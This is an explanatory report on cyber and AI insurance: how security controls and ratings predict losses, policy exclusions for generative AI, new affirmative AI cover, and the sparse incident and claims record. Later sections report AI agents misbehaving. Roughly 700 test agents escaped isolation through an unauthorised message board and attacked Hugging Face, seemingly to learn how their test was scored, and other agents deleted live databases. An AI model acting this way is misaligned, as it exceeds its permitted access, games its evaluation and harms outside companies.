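Marsh's follow-up, *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025), reports much smaller figures. Companies that regularly rehearse their response to an attack were 13% less likely to have a material incident. Companies whose MFA resists phishing were 9% less likely to have a breach than companies with weaker MFA. Each increase of 25 percentage points in the share of computers with EDR was associated with a further 10% reduction. The 2023 ratio for hardening is equivalent to an 82% reduction.

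By 2025 between 90% and 100% of the companies had some form of MFA, according to Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025), so there were few without it to compare. The analysts instead compared strong MFA with ordinary MFA, where the gap should be smaller than between MFA and none. The share of companies with a target date for patching critical flaws also rose, from 53% to 89%, and the share with EDR rose from 82% to 91%. Insurers had made many of these controls a condition of cover, so asking about them became less useful for telling customers apart.

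That does not explain the whole gap between the two studies. Going from no EDR to EDR on every computer is four steps of 25 percentage points. If the 10% reductions compound, the full change cuts the chance of a breach by 34%, whereas the 2023 ratio for endpoint security implies a 55% cut. The two studies may have counted different incidents, since the earlier one included warnings that cost insurers nothing. The software has also changed, and chance could account for some of the gap.

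The follow-up supports asking more detailed questions. Monitoring by a security team worked better when the team was on duty around the clock, and the quality of staff training mattered more than its frequency, according to Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025). Woods and Seymour had similarly concluded from the earlier studies that how a company implements a control seems to matter more than whether it has one. An insurer that relies on yes-or-no answers will miss much of the difference in how companies implement controls.

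### Ratings measured before the losses

Marsh McLennan came closer to a real test of prediction in its study of Bitsight's security ratings, *Quantifying relationships between cybersecurity performance and likelihood of cybersecurity incidents* (2022). The analysts took each company's rating at the start of a year and counted the malicious attacks it reported to insurers during that year. The study covered about 12,000 companies and almost 16,000 company-years from 2018 to 2021. The incident rate was 2.35%, or roughly 375 incidents.

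| Bitsight rating at the start of the year | Chance of an incident compared with the top band |
|---|---|
| 750 or more | 1.0 |
| 700–750 | 1.1 |
| 650–700 | 1.5 |
| 500–650 | 3.2 |
| 300–500 | 4.8 |

The rating barely separates good companies from very good ones, but it identifies a group with several times the risk. Of the 14 measures that correlated significantly with incidents, how quickly a company patches its systems had the strongest correlation. The overall rating ranked fifth because Bitsight had given more weight to less predictive measures. Bitsight planned to revise its formula based partly on these results. A revised rating would need a new test on later claims, because testing it on the incidents that helped shape it would not show whether it can predict new ones.

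Bitsight has a commercial interest in the findings. It publishes the study on its own site and promotes its data to insurers, including those that already use it. Marsh McLennan ran the analysis and did not share the claims data with Bitsight, which gives some protection against a biased result but less against selective publication. As Woods and Seymour note, the public is unlikely to see a study in which a vendor found its own product ineffective.

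Rating companies sometimes revise old scores after an incident. If a rating company lowers a firm's January score after a breach in June, a later analysis will appear to show that the January score predicted the breach. Pain and Romanosky list such revisions among the reasons for caution about ratings. Marsh McLennan does not say whether Bitsight supplied the scores as originally issued. An insurer can avoid the problem by saving the score on the day it quotes a price.

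### What security adds to size and industry

An applicant's industry, which an insurer already knows, helps predict incidents. In the 2023 questionnaire study, 18.8% of educational institutions had an incident, compared with 7.0% of manufacturers. This ratio of 2.7 is larger than for any security control except hardening and managed administrator rights. Part of the gap may reflect security, since only 16% of educational institutions managed administrator rights, compared with 35% of manufacturers. But an insurer that charged educational institutions more would already account for that part without asking about their security.

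Company size can predict cyber losses better than security measurements do. A large company has more machines for an attacker to try and more employees who might open a malicious email. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re built a model from company data, scans and claims, and found that revenue was the best predictor of claims (Gallagher, 2022). Patching speed was the best predictor among the scan measurements, and only a small share of the scan data improved the predictions. Woods and Seymour cite an academic study of web-hosting companies in which the number of internet addresses and domains explained 71% of the variation in abuse of their networks. Adding dozens of security indicators explained another 3%. Abuse, such as hosting a fraudulent website, is a different outcome from an insurance claim, so the gap between size and security may be smaller for insured losses.

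The Bitsight comparison does not adjust for size or industry, so companies with low ratings may be riskier partly because they are larger or in more vulnerable industries. Gallagher Re's later study, *Scanning the Horizon* (Pocock and Poynter, 2024), deals with this better. It used Bitsight's data on more than 62,000 companies, according to Bitsight's summary. Pocock and Poynter compared companies' security at the time of underwriting with their later claims, and tested the model on data not used to build it. Dropping the 20% of customers the model rated worst would have reduced the loss ratio by 16.35%, Carrier Management (2024) reported.

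That would take a loss ratio of 60% down to about 50%. If the worst fifth of customers paid a fifth of the premiums, they must have produced about a third of the claims, or twice as much per dollar of premium as everyone else. A loss ratio compares claims with the premiums insurers charged, so the improvement comes on top of any differences in risk that those premiums already reflected. This is probably the best evidence that security measurements can help insurers select customers, but two-thirds of the claims still came from customers the model would have kept. Gallagher Re, like Marsh, also sells services to the industry it studies.

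Many insurers seem to make little use of this information. Dingchen Ning of the University of St. Gallen, whose results Pain and Romanosky summarise, studied US policies sold through a large broker between 2019 and 2022. Companies with worse outside scores or past incidents were more likely to buy cover. A company's questionnaire answers predicted whether it obtained a policy, but its outside score did not. Small companies' scores made no meaningful difference to their premiums. Insurers protected themselves mainly by limiting the amount of cover. They may make little use of the scores partly because usually only large insurers have access to them.

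### Predicting losses and preventing them

Even a control that predicts losses well may do little to prevent them. None of these studies randomly assigned controls to companies, and companies that adopt one control tend to adopt others.

Marsh McLennan warns against multiplying the 2023 ratios, because each was calculated without adjusting for the other controls and so includes part of their effect. An insurer that followed the usual practice in rate schedules and multiplied the four largest (5.58 × 2.92 × 2.23 × 2.19) would get the misleading result that a company with none of those controls was about 80 times as likely to have an incident as a company with all of them. To find each control's separate effect, analysts would have to compare companies that differ only in that control.

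The analysts left incident planning out in 2023 because they expected it to affect the severity of attacks more than their frequency. Two years later it ranked fifth among the controls associated with fewer breaches. Marsh thinks rehearsals encourage companies to improve their other defences. That is plausible, but companies that rehearse attacks were probably better run to begin with. Woods and Seymour point to similar evidence in a study of ransomware victims, in which 69% of companies with MFA paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. MFA does not restore encrypted files, so the companies that had it were probably better prepared in other ways.

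The bias can also make a useful control look ineffective. Banks invest heavily in security and still suffer many attacks, because criminals have more to gain from attacking them. This could be why some forms of MFA scored below 1 in the questionnaire study. Microsoft found that MFA reduced the risk of an account being compromised by 99%, and Google found that a device-based version stopped 94% of phishing attacks and 76% of targeted ones. Those studies looked at individual accounts, but a company may have thousands, and an attacker needs only one unprotected account.

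The British government's Cyber Essentials scheme certifies that a company has basic protections. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reports that organisations with these controls make 92% fewer insurance claims, but some of that difference may come from the kind of company that seeks a certificate. In a technical study of the scheme, researchers picked 200 software flaws at random, found that 137 could affect four imaginary companies, and judged that the scheme's controls would fully or partly deal with 98.5% of those 137. Woods and Seymour expect the real protection to be well below that, because the researchers assumed that companies would install patches promptly and chose the flaws at random. Attackers exploit only about 5% of known flaws, generally those that offer the best return for the effort.

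Woods and Seymour nevertheless think people can take the warning about correlation too far. Hardening and fast patching rank near the top in studies that use different data and methods, and there is a clear technical reason why each should work. An insurer therefore has better grounds for rewarding them than for rewarding a control that did well in a single questionnaire. But the insurer could not tell from these studies whether the right discount is 10% or 50%.

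### Attackers who adapt and claims files with gaps

Results from past attacks can go out of date. For example, some criminals now use tools that get around basic MFA. The questionnaire study appeared in April 2023 but used incidents only up to November 2021, and it reported that newer products had already replaced some of the endpoint software it tested. An insurer using the results to price a 2024 policy would have relied on evidence from about three years earlier.

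Some findings are likely to become outdated sooner than others. Woods and Seymour report Coalition's finding that companies with exposed devices from the network-equipment maker Fortinet were three times as likely to make a claim. That could change quickly if Fortinet fixed its products or attackers found an easier target. Patching and reducing the number of exposed systems have been sound advice for decades, but neither would help against a criminal who deceives staff with a faked video of the chief executive, because that attack need not involve breaking into the network.

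To keep the evidence current, insurers would have to record which controls were working when each loss happened. *The Data that Drives Cyber Insurance* (2020) describes a focus group in which underwriters, actuaries and claims specialists identified gaps at several stages of data collection and discussed a dataset that competing insurers could share. Claims staff mainly need to know whether the policy covers a loss and how much to pay. They can often settle that without finding out whether endpoint detection and response (EDR) software was running on the server where the attack began, and investigators sometimes avoid writing a formal report. If a company told its insurer that it used EDR and then suffered a ransomware attack, the insurer may never learn whether the software failed, was switched off, or was never installed on that server.

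## What insurers now cover and exclude when AI causes a loss

A measurement can help to price a policy only if the policy covers the losses that the measurement predicts. Suppose 40% of the travel company's $3,000 expected loss comes from refunds its agent pays by mistake, and tests show that a new version of the agent makes half as many of these mistakes. If the policy covers both the company's own losses and its customers' claims, the expected loss falls by $600 and the premium by about $920. If it covers only customers' claims, the insurer has no reason to change the price, however good the tests are. Insurers therefore need to settle what a policy covers before they decide which tests to ask for. Many policies do not mention AI, so it is often unclear which AI losses they cover.

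### Silent cover

Silent cover is cover for a risk that a policy neither names nor excludes. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) describes it in professional indemnity, public liability and cyber policies, and in directors and officers insurance, which covers managers sued over how they ran a company. For example, an insurer that covers a recruitment agency against professional mistakes probably also covers mistakes the agency makes using a chatbot, even if the insurer didn't ask about chatbots on the application form.

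Insurers have usually charged nothing for this. In February 2026, the reinsurance broker Lockton Re wrote that general liability insurers do not model, underwrite or price AI risks. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites this statement and a 2025 survey of 144 Lloyd's of London market participants, which found that underwriters collect little data on how policyholders use AI.

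Trout and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is silent, meaning that policies neither explicitly cover nor exclude it. Rosanes's *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* reports that they find most of it in cyber, general liability, directors and officers, and technology errors and omissions policies. The figure is necessarily rough because insurers know very little about who uses agents. The lead author's employer also sells the alternative, explicit AI coverage.

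Insurers had the same problem with hacking about twenty years ago. According to *Arising Out of AI* (Lyons, 2026), they found that ordinary property and liability policies covered data breaches that premiums didn't account for. Over the 2000s and 2010s, they excluded electronic data and cyber losses from general liability policies, and specialist cyber insurers took on those risks. CSIS estimates that the whole process took roughly two decades.

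Many insurers expect AI to follow the same course, but AI is harder to separate from a company's other risks. A hack is a distinct event, whereas employees may use AI to write a contract, screen job applicants or design a product, so an AI exclusion can remove part of the cover for almost any kind of work. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’*, a law firm's guide for policyholders, similarly says that a company that does not think of itself as an AI business can still have AI losses through its staff and suppliers.

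### The new exclusions

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, drafts the standard wording on which most US general liability insurers rely. A general liability policy covers bodily injury and property damage under its Coverage A, and "personal and advertising injury", such as defamation, under its Coverage B. In January 2026, three optional ISO endorsements took effect that exclude losses from generative AI:

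- CG 40 47 removes them from both Coverage A and Coverage B.
- CG 40 48 removes them from Coverage B only.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from a separate policy form for products and completed work.

An insurer worried mainly about a chatbot defaming people can therefore use CG 40 48 and still cover injuries. That form, Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), defines generative AI as a machine-based system, trained on data, with the "ability to create content or responses", including text, images and code. CG 35 08 uses the same definition.

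This definition may cover more than what is usually called generative AI. Lyons gives the example of a badly calibrated AI vision system that passes an entire run of defective products. Few engineers would call that generative AI, but the system learned from data, and an insurer could argue that "pass" is a response. The definition also does not distinguish a company's own AI from a service it buys. Analysts at Insuraviews, a company that tracks insurance filings, say this will give insurers a "broad sweep" when claims arrive (*Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from Big “I”, an association of US insurance agents).

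The endorsements exclude injury or damage "arising out of" generative AI, and insurers and policyholders are likely to disagree about how close the connection must be. For example, a roofer might ask a chatbot to turn a manufacturer's instructions into a checklist. The checklist leaves out a seal, and the roof leaks and ruins the customer's ceiling. The damage would not have happened without the chatbot's mistake, but the roofer could also have noticed the missing seal. The insurer need not pay if a court asks only whether AI contributed to the damage, but a court that looks for the main cause may well blame ordinary bad workmanship instead. US courts have often read "arising out of" to require only a loose causal link, but they also tend to interpret unclear exclusions against the insurer that wrote them.

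The insurance lawyer Alana McMullin said in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) that no leading case had settled the matter by July 2026. John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, has warned that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

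Some insurers have gone further than ISO. W.R. Berkley wrote an "absolute" exclusion for directors and officers, errors and omissions, and fiduciary policies. It applies to "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI by anyone, according to Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. Because an allegation is enough, a company that never used AI could lose its cover if the person suing it says it did. The exclusion also applies to failing to notice that someone else's material came from AI. An accountant who relied on a client's AI-generated invoices might have to pay for their own defence.

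Other insurers cover AI losses but cap them at a small fraction of the policy's overall limit. ISO confirmed in July 2026 that it was drafting another set of exclusions specifically for AI agents, according to CSIS.

### Approved, but how widely used?

State regulators have rarely objected to the new exclusions. They approved more than 80% of large insurers' requests, according to an investigation by The Information that CSIS cites. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* adds that Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most. Insuraviews found that regulators had approved only about 41% of filings from January to late April 2026, but had refused less than 1%, so most of the rest were presumably still pending. When regulators refused, they objected to exclusions that were too broad, did not define generative AI or conflicted with new state AI laws.

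An insurer that gets approval for an exclusion does not have to use it. AIG obtained approval and said it had no current plans to use it. Big "I" describes such filings as a "back-pocket tool" that an underwriter might apply only to riskier customers. Before the ISO forms took effect, a co-founder of Testudo, which sells AI liability insurance, predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt them immediately. In July 2026 Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the forms, told Insurance Journal he did not know how many insurers had adopted them.

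Later reports suggest that AI exclusions are spreading. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, counted 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force in August, with no replacement cover on sale in the admitted market. In November, Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, reported that exclusions were spreading through both general liability and errors and omissions policies, and that most clients had not checked theirs. Neither report gives the share of businesses that have lost cover, and filings would not show it, because surplus lines insurers can add exclusions without seeking approval. Some did so before ISO's forms existed.

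Research by the broker Willis, cited by Rosanes, found that between January 2025 and January 2026 professional liability insurers replaced policies that didn't mention AI with policies that either explicitly covered it or contained an absolute exclusion for it. Two companies using the same AI agent may now differ in whether they are covered, because they renewed with different insurers.

### One deleted database, three policies

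Suppose an application vendor sells the travel company a second agent, which tidies the company's booking records. The agent misclassifies the live database as an old copy and deletes it. It uses only the access the travel company gave it, and no intruder is involved. Restoring the data costs $100,000, and lost bookings cost another $300,000. The travel company claims on its own insurance and sues the vendor, which passes the claim to its insurers.

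The vendor's general liability policy is the least likely to pay. It covers damage to tangible property, and insurers excluded lost data from such policies when they dealt with silent cyber cover, so the claim would probably fail even without an AI exclusion such as CG 40 47. That exclusion would matter if the same mistake caused physical damage, for example by switching off a refrigerated warehouse and spoiling the food.

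A cyber policy covers the relevant costs, including restoring data and lost income. But most cyber policies require a specific security event, such as unauthorised access, Reuters reported in *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Claims Journal, August 2026). This agent had authorisation, so the loss may not meet that requirement. Karthik Ramakrishnan, who runs the AI insurer Armilla, told Reuters that the hard cases have no conventional attacker and possibly no unauthorised use of credentials.

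Coverage may depend on how the policy defines its terms. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, a review with input from about 700 security chiefs advised them to check how their policies define "user", according to CSIS. If "user" means an employee or contractor, the policy may not cover what an agent does. Some cyber policies also cover system failures that no attacker caused. This coverage would suit the travel company better if the policy's definition of a failure includes a command that authorised software carried out exactly as given.

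Technology errors and omissions insurance fits the vendor's side of the loss best, because it covers a technology company's liability for mistakes in its products and services. The insurer could still refuse to pay if the policy excludes AI errors or decisions, and Fenwick reports that some insurers have introduced such exclusions. The vendor could also deny that it made a mistake and argue that the travel company gave the agent too much access. If a court agreed, neither the vendor nor its insurer would owe anything. The travel company probably has no such policy of its own, because it sells holidays rather than technology.

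Even a valid claim against the vendor may recover little. AI vendors' contracts typically cap their liability at 12 months of fees, according to Gallagher Re, which CSIS cites. If the travel company pays $50,000 a year for the agent, the vendor's insurer owes at most $50,000 of the $400,000 loss. The travel company bears the other $350,000 unless its cyber insurer pays.

Which policy applies also depends on the wording of the lawsuit. Fenwick explains that insurers usually look at the legal nature of a claim rather than the technology behind it. A complaint about faulty software points to the errors and omissions policy, one about exposed customer records points to the cyber policy, and a shareholders' lawsuit over poor supervision points to the directors and officers policy. In a guide for risk managers, Chubb warns that many AI incidents may trigger several policies at once. The policyholder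 may then be able to claim from several insurers, or each insurer may consider the loss another's responsibility.

The Geneva Association has published a chart of gaps in insurance for AI losses, adapted from work by the broker Aon. It compares 14 kinds of AI loss with eight kinds of corporate insurance. Of the 112 combinations, CSIS counts 13 with cover available, nine with limited cover and 90 without. The figure of 90 exaggerates the problem, because a company needs only one of its policies to cover each kind of loss. Crime insurance, for example, isn't meant to cover biased hiring. A more serious problem is that some kinds of AI loss had no cover under any of the eight kinds of insurance.

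### How cyber insurers changed their wording in 2026

Reuters reported in August that most cyber insurers were clarifying how existing terms apply to AI, and that few were adding exclusions. It interviewed eight executives for the report, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their agents had escaped from test environments and attacked other companies. MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their cyber policies and adapting the language. Ryan Kratz, MSIG's head of cyber for North America, said insurers would need to keep doing so as AI becomes able to find weaknesses and carry out attacks by itself.

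QBE said it was adding protection for specific AI risks. If an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident, the cyber policy covers the resulting losses. QBE calls AI "a risk amplifier, not a fundamentally new cyber risk". This coverage helps a company hacked by a criminal's AI, but it does less for the travel company, which is disputing with its insurer whether the deletion was a cyber incident.

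Beazley has made the most concrete changes. Its "clarifying endorsement" deals with attackers who use AI but leaves open questions about the client's own AI (Rosanes, *What Beazley's AI cyber endorsement does and doesn't cover*, 2026). Beazley has also added explicit cover for two losses that need no attacker: allegations that a company's use of AI broke regulations, and income the company loses because it has to shut down an AI system (Business Quarter, *Beazley expands cyber cover for AI failures*, 2026). The travel company could perhaps claim for income it lost while the agent was off, but that would not clearly include the cost of restoring the database.

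Clearer wording can also narrow cover. An old policy that never mentioned AI might have paid for an unusual loss, but an endorsement that lists covered events gives the insurer a reason to refuse any loss not on the list. Fenwick raises this concern about AI endorsements generally.

Reuters found that some insurers are also discussing exclusions. One would apply when a single model causes losses at many companies at once. Another concerns agents that work as designed but make a costly decision, which some insurers may classify as a non-cyber event. The deleted database could well fall into that category.

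### Policies written for AI

Affirmative policies explicitly mention AI and specify what they cover. They differ most in their trigger, the event that makes the insurer pay. Testudo's policy is "claims-made", meaning it covers claims that people bring while the policy is in force. Munich Re pays when a system's measured performance falls below an agreed level.

The table below compares four products, using descriptions by CSIS and, for Testudo, the terms that Big "I" reported before the policy launched in January 2026. Public descriptions give much more detail about what these policies cover than about what they exclude or what evidence an applicant must supply. A dash marks a term missing from those descriptions.

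| Insurer | Buyers | What it covers | Highest limit | Who cannot use it | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | Companies with AI agents, including the voice company ElevenLabs | Losses from AI agents | $50 million | — | — (AIUC also certifies agents, under its own AIUC-1 standard) |
| Armilla | — | Underperformance, false or inaccurate output, regulatory violations | $25 million | — | — |
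| Testudo | Medium-sized and large companies that use a vendor's generative AI | Other people's claims for financial loss, injury, property damage, defamation, copyright infringement or disclosed data | — | Model developers, and vendors that sell or customise AI | No "invasive, time-consuming audits" |
| AXA XL (addition to a cyber policy) | Companies that develop or deploy their own generative AI models | Poisoned training data, infringement of usage rights, violations of the EU's AI Act | — | Users of outside services such as ChatGPT | — |

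Testudo and AXA XL cover nearly opposite kinds of customers. Testudo sells to companies that use AI vendors' products, because it expects the vendors to have errors and omissions insurance already. AXA XL covers companies that control their own models. CSIS thinks these companies are easier to underwrite, because the insurer can check how they obtained their training data and tested their models. Companies that rent a model cannot give their insurer this information, but they far outnumber the companies that build their own.

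The vendor of the database agent could not buy Testudo's policy. The travel company could, but the policy would cover only claims that others made against the company, such as those from customers who lost their holidays, and not the company's own lost data. Even the customers' claims might not be covered, because Testudo covers errors "arising from AI outputs" and deleting a file may not count as an output. Armilla's cover for underperformance looks closer to the travel company's own loss, though confirming that would require checking the full contract.

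The triggers also affect which assurance metrics an insurer can use. A test that measures how often a system makes mistakes corresponds directly to Munich Re's trigger. It is less useful for Testudo's, because most mistakes never lead to a lawsuit. An agent might misstate a baggage allowance a thousand times without anyone suing, then misstate a visa rule once and cause a customer to miss a wedding and sue. To price a policy like Testudo's, an insurer needs to know what people sue over as well as how often the agent is wrong. Testudo therefore tracks AI litigation. It does not use audits, which shows that an insurer can sell affirmative AI cover without inspecting the AI.

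Larger insurers are also adding AI to their existing policies. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven product lines in June 2026, according to CSIS, and Beazley's underwriters now ask about AI governance as a condition of cover. Insuraviews expects some insurers to exclude AI altogether and others to restore cover for AI that the customer has disclosed and an auditor can check. In the second case, whether a policyholder had any AI cover would depend on an audit, even if the audit never affected the premium.

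### How much AI cover companies buy

There seems to be no yearly count of AI insurance policies and premiums like NAIC's for cyber insurance. Such a count would be hard to make because an insurer like CFC does not necessarily charge separately for the AI part of a policy. The evidence suggests a small market. Fenwick describes affirmative AI products as early and not yet widely adopted, and the estimate by Trout and colleagues implies that less than 10% of agent exposure has affirmative cover.

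OpenAI made the largest known purchase of cover. By October 2025, it had obtained up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, according to a Financial Times report that CSIS cites. That is six times AIUC's highest limit, but a fifth of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay in a single copyright settlement. Aon, which arranged OpenAI's cover, said insurers did not yet have enough capacity for model developers.

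In a Geneva Association survey of 600 people who buy corporate insurance in six countries, over 90% saw a need for AI cover, and more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% extra for it. Their answers didn't commit them to buying, however, and 10% may not be enough. If the travel company pays $20,000 for its existing liability insurance, an extra 10% is $2,000, but an insurer would need $5,000 to cover the customer-service agent alone.

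## What AI incidents, lawsuits and claims show so far

The $5,000 premium for the travel company's customer-service agent is based on an invented 5% chance of a claim each year. To estimate that chance from past losses, an insurer could start with public records of AI failures. The AI Incident Database (2026), a public collection of reported AI harms, had more than 1,600 numbered incidents by July 2026. But an insurer could use few of them to set a price, because press reports seldom include what a failure cost or whether anyone was insured against it.

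### Incidents, claims, lawsuits and paid losses

Suppose the agent gives 200 customers the wrong deadline for cancelling a holiday. Each wrong answer is an incident, an event in which an AI system caused harm or could have. Most customers never need to cancel. Ten ask for their money back, and the company repays eight of them itself. The other two demand compensation, and the company passes their demands to its insurer, which records two claims. One customer settles for $4,000, which the company pays because its deductible is $10,000. The other sues and wins $35,000, of which the insurer pays $25,000, its only paid loss from the 200 incidents.

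Incident and lawsuit counts don't show an insurer how often it will pay for losses or how large those losses will be. They also miss many losses that a company bears itself. Mills (2026) reports in *75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias* that in April 2026 a coding agent deleted a live database and all its backups in nine seconds. The owner of such a database may have a large insured loss without suing anyone.

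AI failures seem to be common, yet few appear in claims records. Mills reports that in an October 2026 study by the standards organisation BSI, three in four businesses had experienced an AI failure in the past year. However, AI is not among the top 20 categories in the insurer Allianz Commercial's claims data, although businesses rank it as their second-biggest risk (Hinton, 2026, *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*).

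Allianz says few AI losses have been confirmed because insurers file many of them under cyber, directors and officers, or product liability, and most insurers have no system for tracking AI's part in a claim. Michael Daum, who runs Allianz's AI claims centre, calls the confirmed losses "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg". Most AI failures may also cost too little to exceed a deductible. No one can tell from claims records how much each explanation contributes until claims staff start noting whether AI played a part.

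### Deepfakes, copyright and very few deployers

*The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the research organisation RAND, uses two public databases alongside insurers' filings and state laws. Hinton (2026) gives their counts in *RAND Read The Filings*. The AI Incident Database held 713 incidents involving generative AI, of which 599 (84%) concerned misinformation and deepfakes, which are fake images, video or audio of real people. The Database of AI Litigation held 249 lawsuits over generative AI, of which 150 (60%) were about intellectual property or how developers had trained their models.

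The researchers sorted the causes into six groups: model errors, security weaknesses, misuse of information or copyrighted work, violations of civil and personal rights, fraud, and bad management. The travel company's insurer would care most about model errors, but most of the records concern other causes. If a criminal imitates a chief executive's voice to steal money, the victim may claim on a crime or cyber policy, but the theft doesn't show how often the victim's own AI fails. A copyright suit over training data is normally a risk for the model's developer rather than for a company using the model.

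That leaves 114 incidents and 99 lawsuits, and some of those lawsuits are also against developers. A few of the 599 misinformation incidents may be ordinary wrong answers from a company's chatbot, so the relevant number of incidents could be somewhat higher than 114. Even so, *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) finds that deployers "barely register in the data yet". Either deployers have had few losses, or their losses rarely reach the press and the courts, as when a company quietly refunds a customer.

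Insurers cannot use incident counts as a substitute for lawsuit counts. *Visible to the Court* (2026) compares US federal court opinions with about 990 recorded AI incidents. Intellectual property accounts for 29% of the opinions, but the closest incident category has only two entries. Failures and limitations of AI systems make up 26% of the incidents and have no clear counterpart among the opinions. Unfair discrimination and unequal performance account for 15% of incidents, while similar topics account for 5% of opinions. Dividing RAND's 249 lawsuits by its 713 incidents gives 35%, but that is not the share of incidents that end in court, because the two databases mostly record different events.

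Researchers' counts of lawsuits also differ. Trout and colleagues started with 411 cases from the litigation database and kept 217 that involved generative AI or similar systems. A report by Gallagher Re, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Testudo counted more than 700 generative AI lawsuits in the United States from 2020 to 2025, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026). Patents and copyright together make up 23% of those cases, compared with RAND's 60% for intellectual property and training.

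The growth rates in the Gallagher Re report imply roughly 350 new cases in 2025, or almost 90 a quarter. The consulting firm J.S. Held, which tracks AI litigation across several jurisdictions, counted only 42 in the second quarter of 2026 (J.S. Held's *Copyright Cases Dominate as Regulatory and Product Liability Challenges Emerge* (2026)). The two trackers probably define an AI lawsuit differently, since filings are unlikely to have halved so quickly when J.S. Held's own count rose by 35% that quarter. The choice of tracker also affects who appears to need insurance most. RAND's figures suggest that developers have the greatest need for liability cover, whereas the Gallagher Re report concludes that deployers bear most of the risk. Testudo, which helped produce that report, sells insurance to deployers.

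The incident data also has problems. The AI Incident Database added 148 entries from May to July 2026, many with "reportedly" or "allegedly" in the title. One of them describes an internal AI agent at Meta that reportedly gave advice which allegedly exposed sensitive data to employees. The MIT AI Risk Repository publishes widely used charts based on this database, but a language model assigns the categories and severity ratings, and the site carries a warning about the quality of the underlying reports.

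### What insurers and brokers report

Surveys of insurers come closer to measuring insured losses. In a survey by Gallagher Re (2026), one in five insurance professionals said a client had suffered an AI-related loss or claim in the previous year. Insurance fully covered just over half of those losses.

The share of clients who had a loss could be far below one in five. If each professional had 50 clients and losses occurred independently, a chance of about 0.45% per client would produce the survey's result. With ten clients each, the chance would be about 2.2%. Professionals can report only the losses they recognise as AI-related, so the true figure may be higher.

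Some of the clearest evidence about deployers may come from law firms, whose professional liability insurers report rising losses as lawyers use more AI (Snape 2026, *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds*). Filing a brief that cites invented cases is a recognisable professional mistake, and the client knows that the lawyer is responsible.

Coalition's *Risk Intelligence Briefing* (2026) uses claims data from more than 110,000 policyholders to examine how AI is changing cyber attacks. The data could help an insurer price the risk of hacks by criminals who use AI, but it would be much less useful for estimating how often the travel company's own AI agent will pay the wrong refund.

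Elsewhere, insurers have had to rely on opinion. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed its members in mid-2025 because the market had no underwriting or claims data on AI. These opinions may be too optimistic. Trout and colleagues report that almost half of the Lloyd's underwriters surveyed thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, but that only one in five businesses in another survey had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

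### From a refund to $1.5 billion

The best-known cases vary widely in size. The table separates what a court, a settlement or the company has established from what a claimant alleges.

| Case | What happened or allegedly happened | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada, 2022 | A chatbot told a passenger he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling | C$812 (about US$600), including interest and fees | A Canadian tribunal ordered payment in 2024 |
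| Wolf River Electric v. Google, 2025 | Google's AI search summary allegedly said, falsely, that Minnesota's attorney general was suing the solar company | At least $110 million sought | Allegation |
| Raine v. OpenAI, 2025 | ChatGPT allegedly encouraged a 16-year-old to take his own life | Unspecified damages | Allegation |
| Authors v. Anthropic, 2025 | Anthropic used pirated books in training | $1.5 billion | Settlement |
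| Hugging Face, 2026 | OpenAI's agents broke into the company's systems | Unknown | OpenAI has acknowledged the break-in; California alleges inadequate safeguards |

Four of the five cases involve model developers. The only deployer was Air Canada, whose loss was far too small for an insurance claim. The Anthropic settlement was about 2.5 million times as large as the Air Canada award, so an average of the two would be useless for pricing either company's policy.

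The Hugging Face break-in was an unusual loss because nobody outside OpenAI was using the AI agents that carried it out. OpenAI was testing their hacking skills in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by the evaluation organisation METR (2026), found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test was scored. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*).

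*A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (Ortutay, 2026) lists other disclosures that followed. By September, Axios was reporting tens of thousands of security incidents involving AI companies' agents, most of which had caused no known harm outside the companies (Marcus, 2026, *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*). Near misses can reveal dangerous weaknesses, so an insurer that ignored them all might overlook the risk of another incident like the one involving Hugging Face. But treating each near miss as a potential claim would make premiums far too high.

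Public lawsuits also probably overstate the average claim, because small disputes often settle privately or never reach court. Testudo put the median award in settled AI lawsuits at $4 million, according to Reuters' *Growing AI liability risks outpace policyholders' ability to address them* (2025). If the travel company's average claim cost that much rather than $60,000, its expected loss would be $200,000 a year, or 40 times its premium.

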